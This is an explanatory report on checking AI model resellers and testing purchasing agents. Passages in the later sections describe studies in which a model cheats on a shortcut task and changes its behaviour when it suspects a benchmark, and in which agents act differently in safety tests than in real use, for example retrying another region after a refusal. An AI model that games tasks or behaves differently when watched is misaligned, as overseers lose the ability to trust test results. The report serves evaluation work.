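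Fingerprinting also has trouble detecting resellers that swap in another model for only some requests, a practice that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. With two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues could detect a budget substitute 95% of the time only if it handled at least 15 to 34% of requests, depending on the models. A dishonest reseller could also train a cheap model to imitate the expected answers.

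A reseller can deliver the right model and still ignore a restriction in the request. In the first round of tests by Wu and colleagues, four of 20 resellers returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off, but none did in the second round. An operator that buys access through a reseller should have its own software reject tool calls returned when tools are off.

### Gaps that testing misses

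The comparison covers only the enforcement points on the company's list, so an old test server missing from that list would not appear in any of the 12 cells, even if it had valid payment credentials. The company can look for such routes by matching every payment on its bank statement to a recorded decision. Any payment without a recorded decision must have avoided the known checks. This method finds a forgotten route only after someone has used it.

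Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version (57% and 53%). The result is tentative because it comes from one artificial task.

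A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave more safely. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was wrong. For example, a purchasing agent might mistake a test of obedience for a test of resourcefulness and try another region because it thinks the tester wants it to.

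It is therefore hard to correct a test result for this effect. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 on this point. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, but cheema found little indication of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

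The problem affects tests of what an agent chooses to do, such as whether it tries region C after a refusal. It doesn't affect tests of software that compares an amount with a limit, so the company can trust the results of those software tests more. To make tests of agents more realistic, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. The purchasing company could replay past orders in the same way, although a new region or product will have no past orders to replay.
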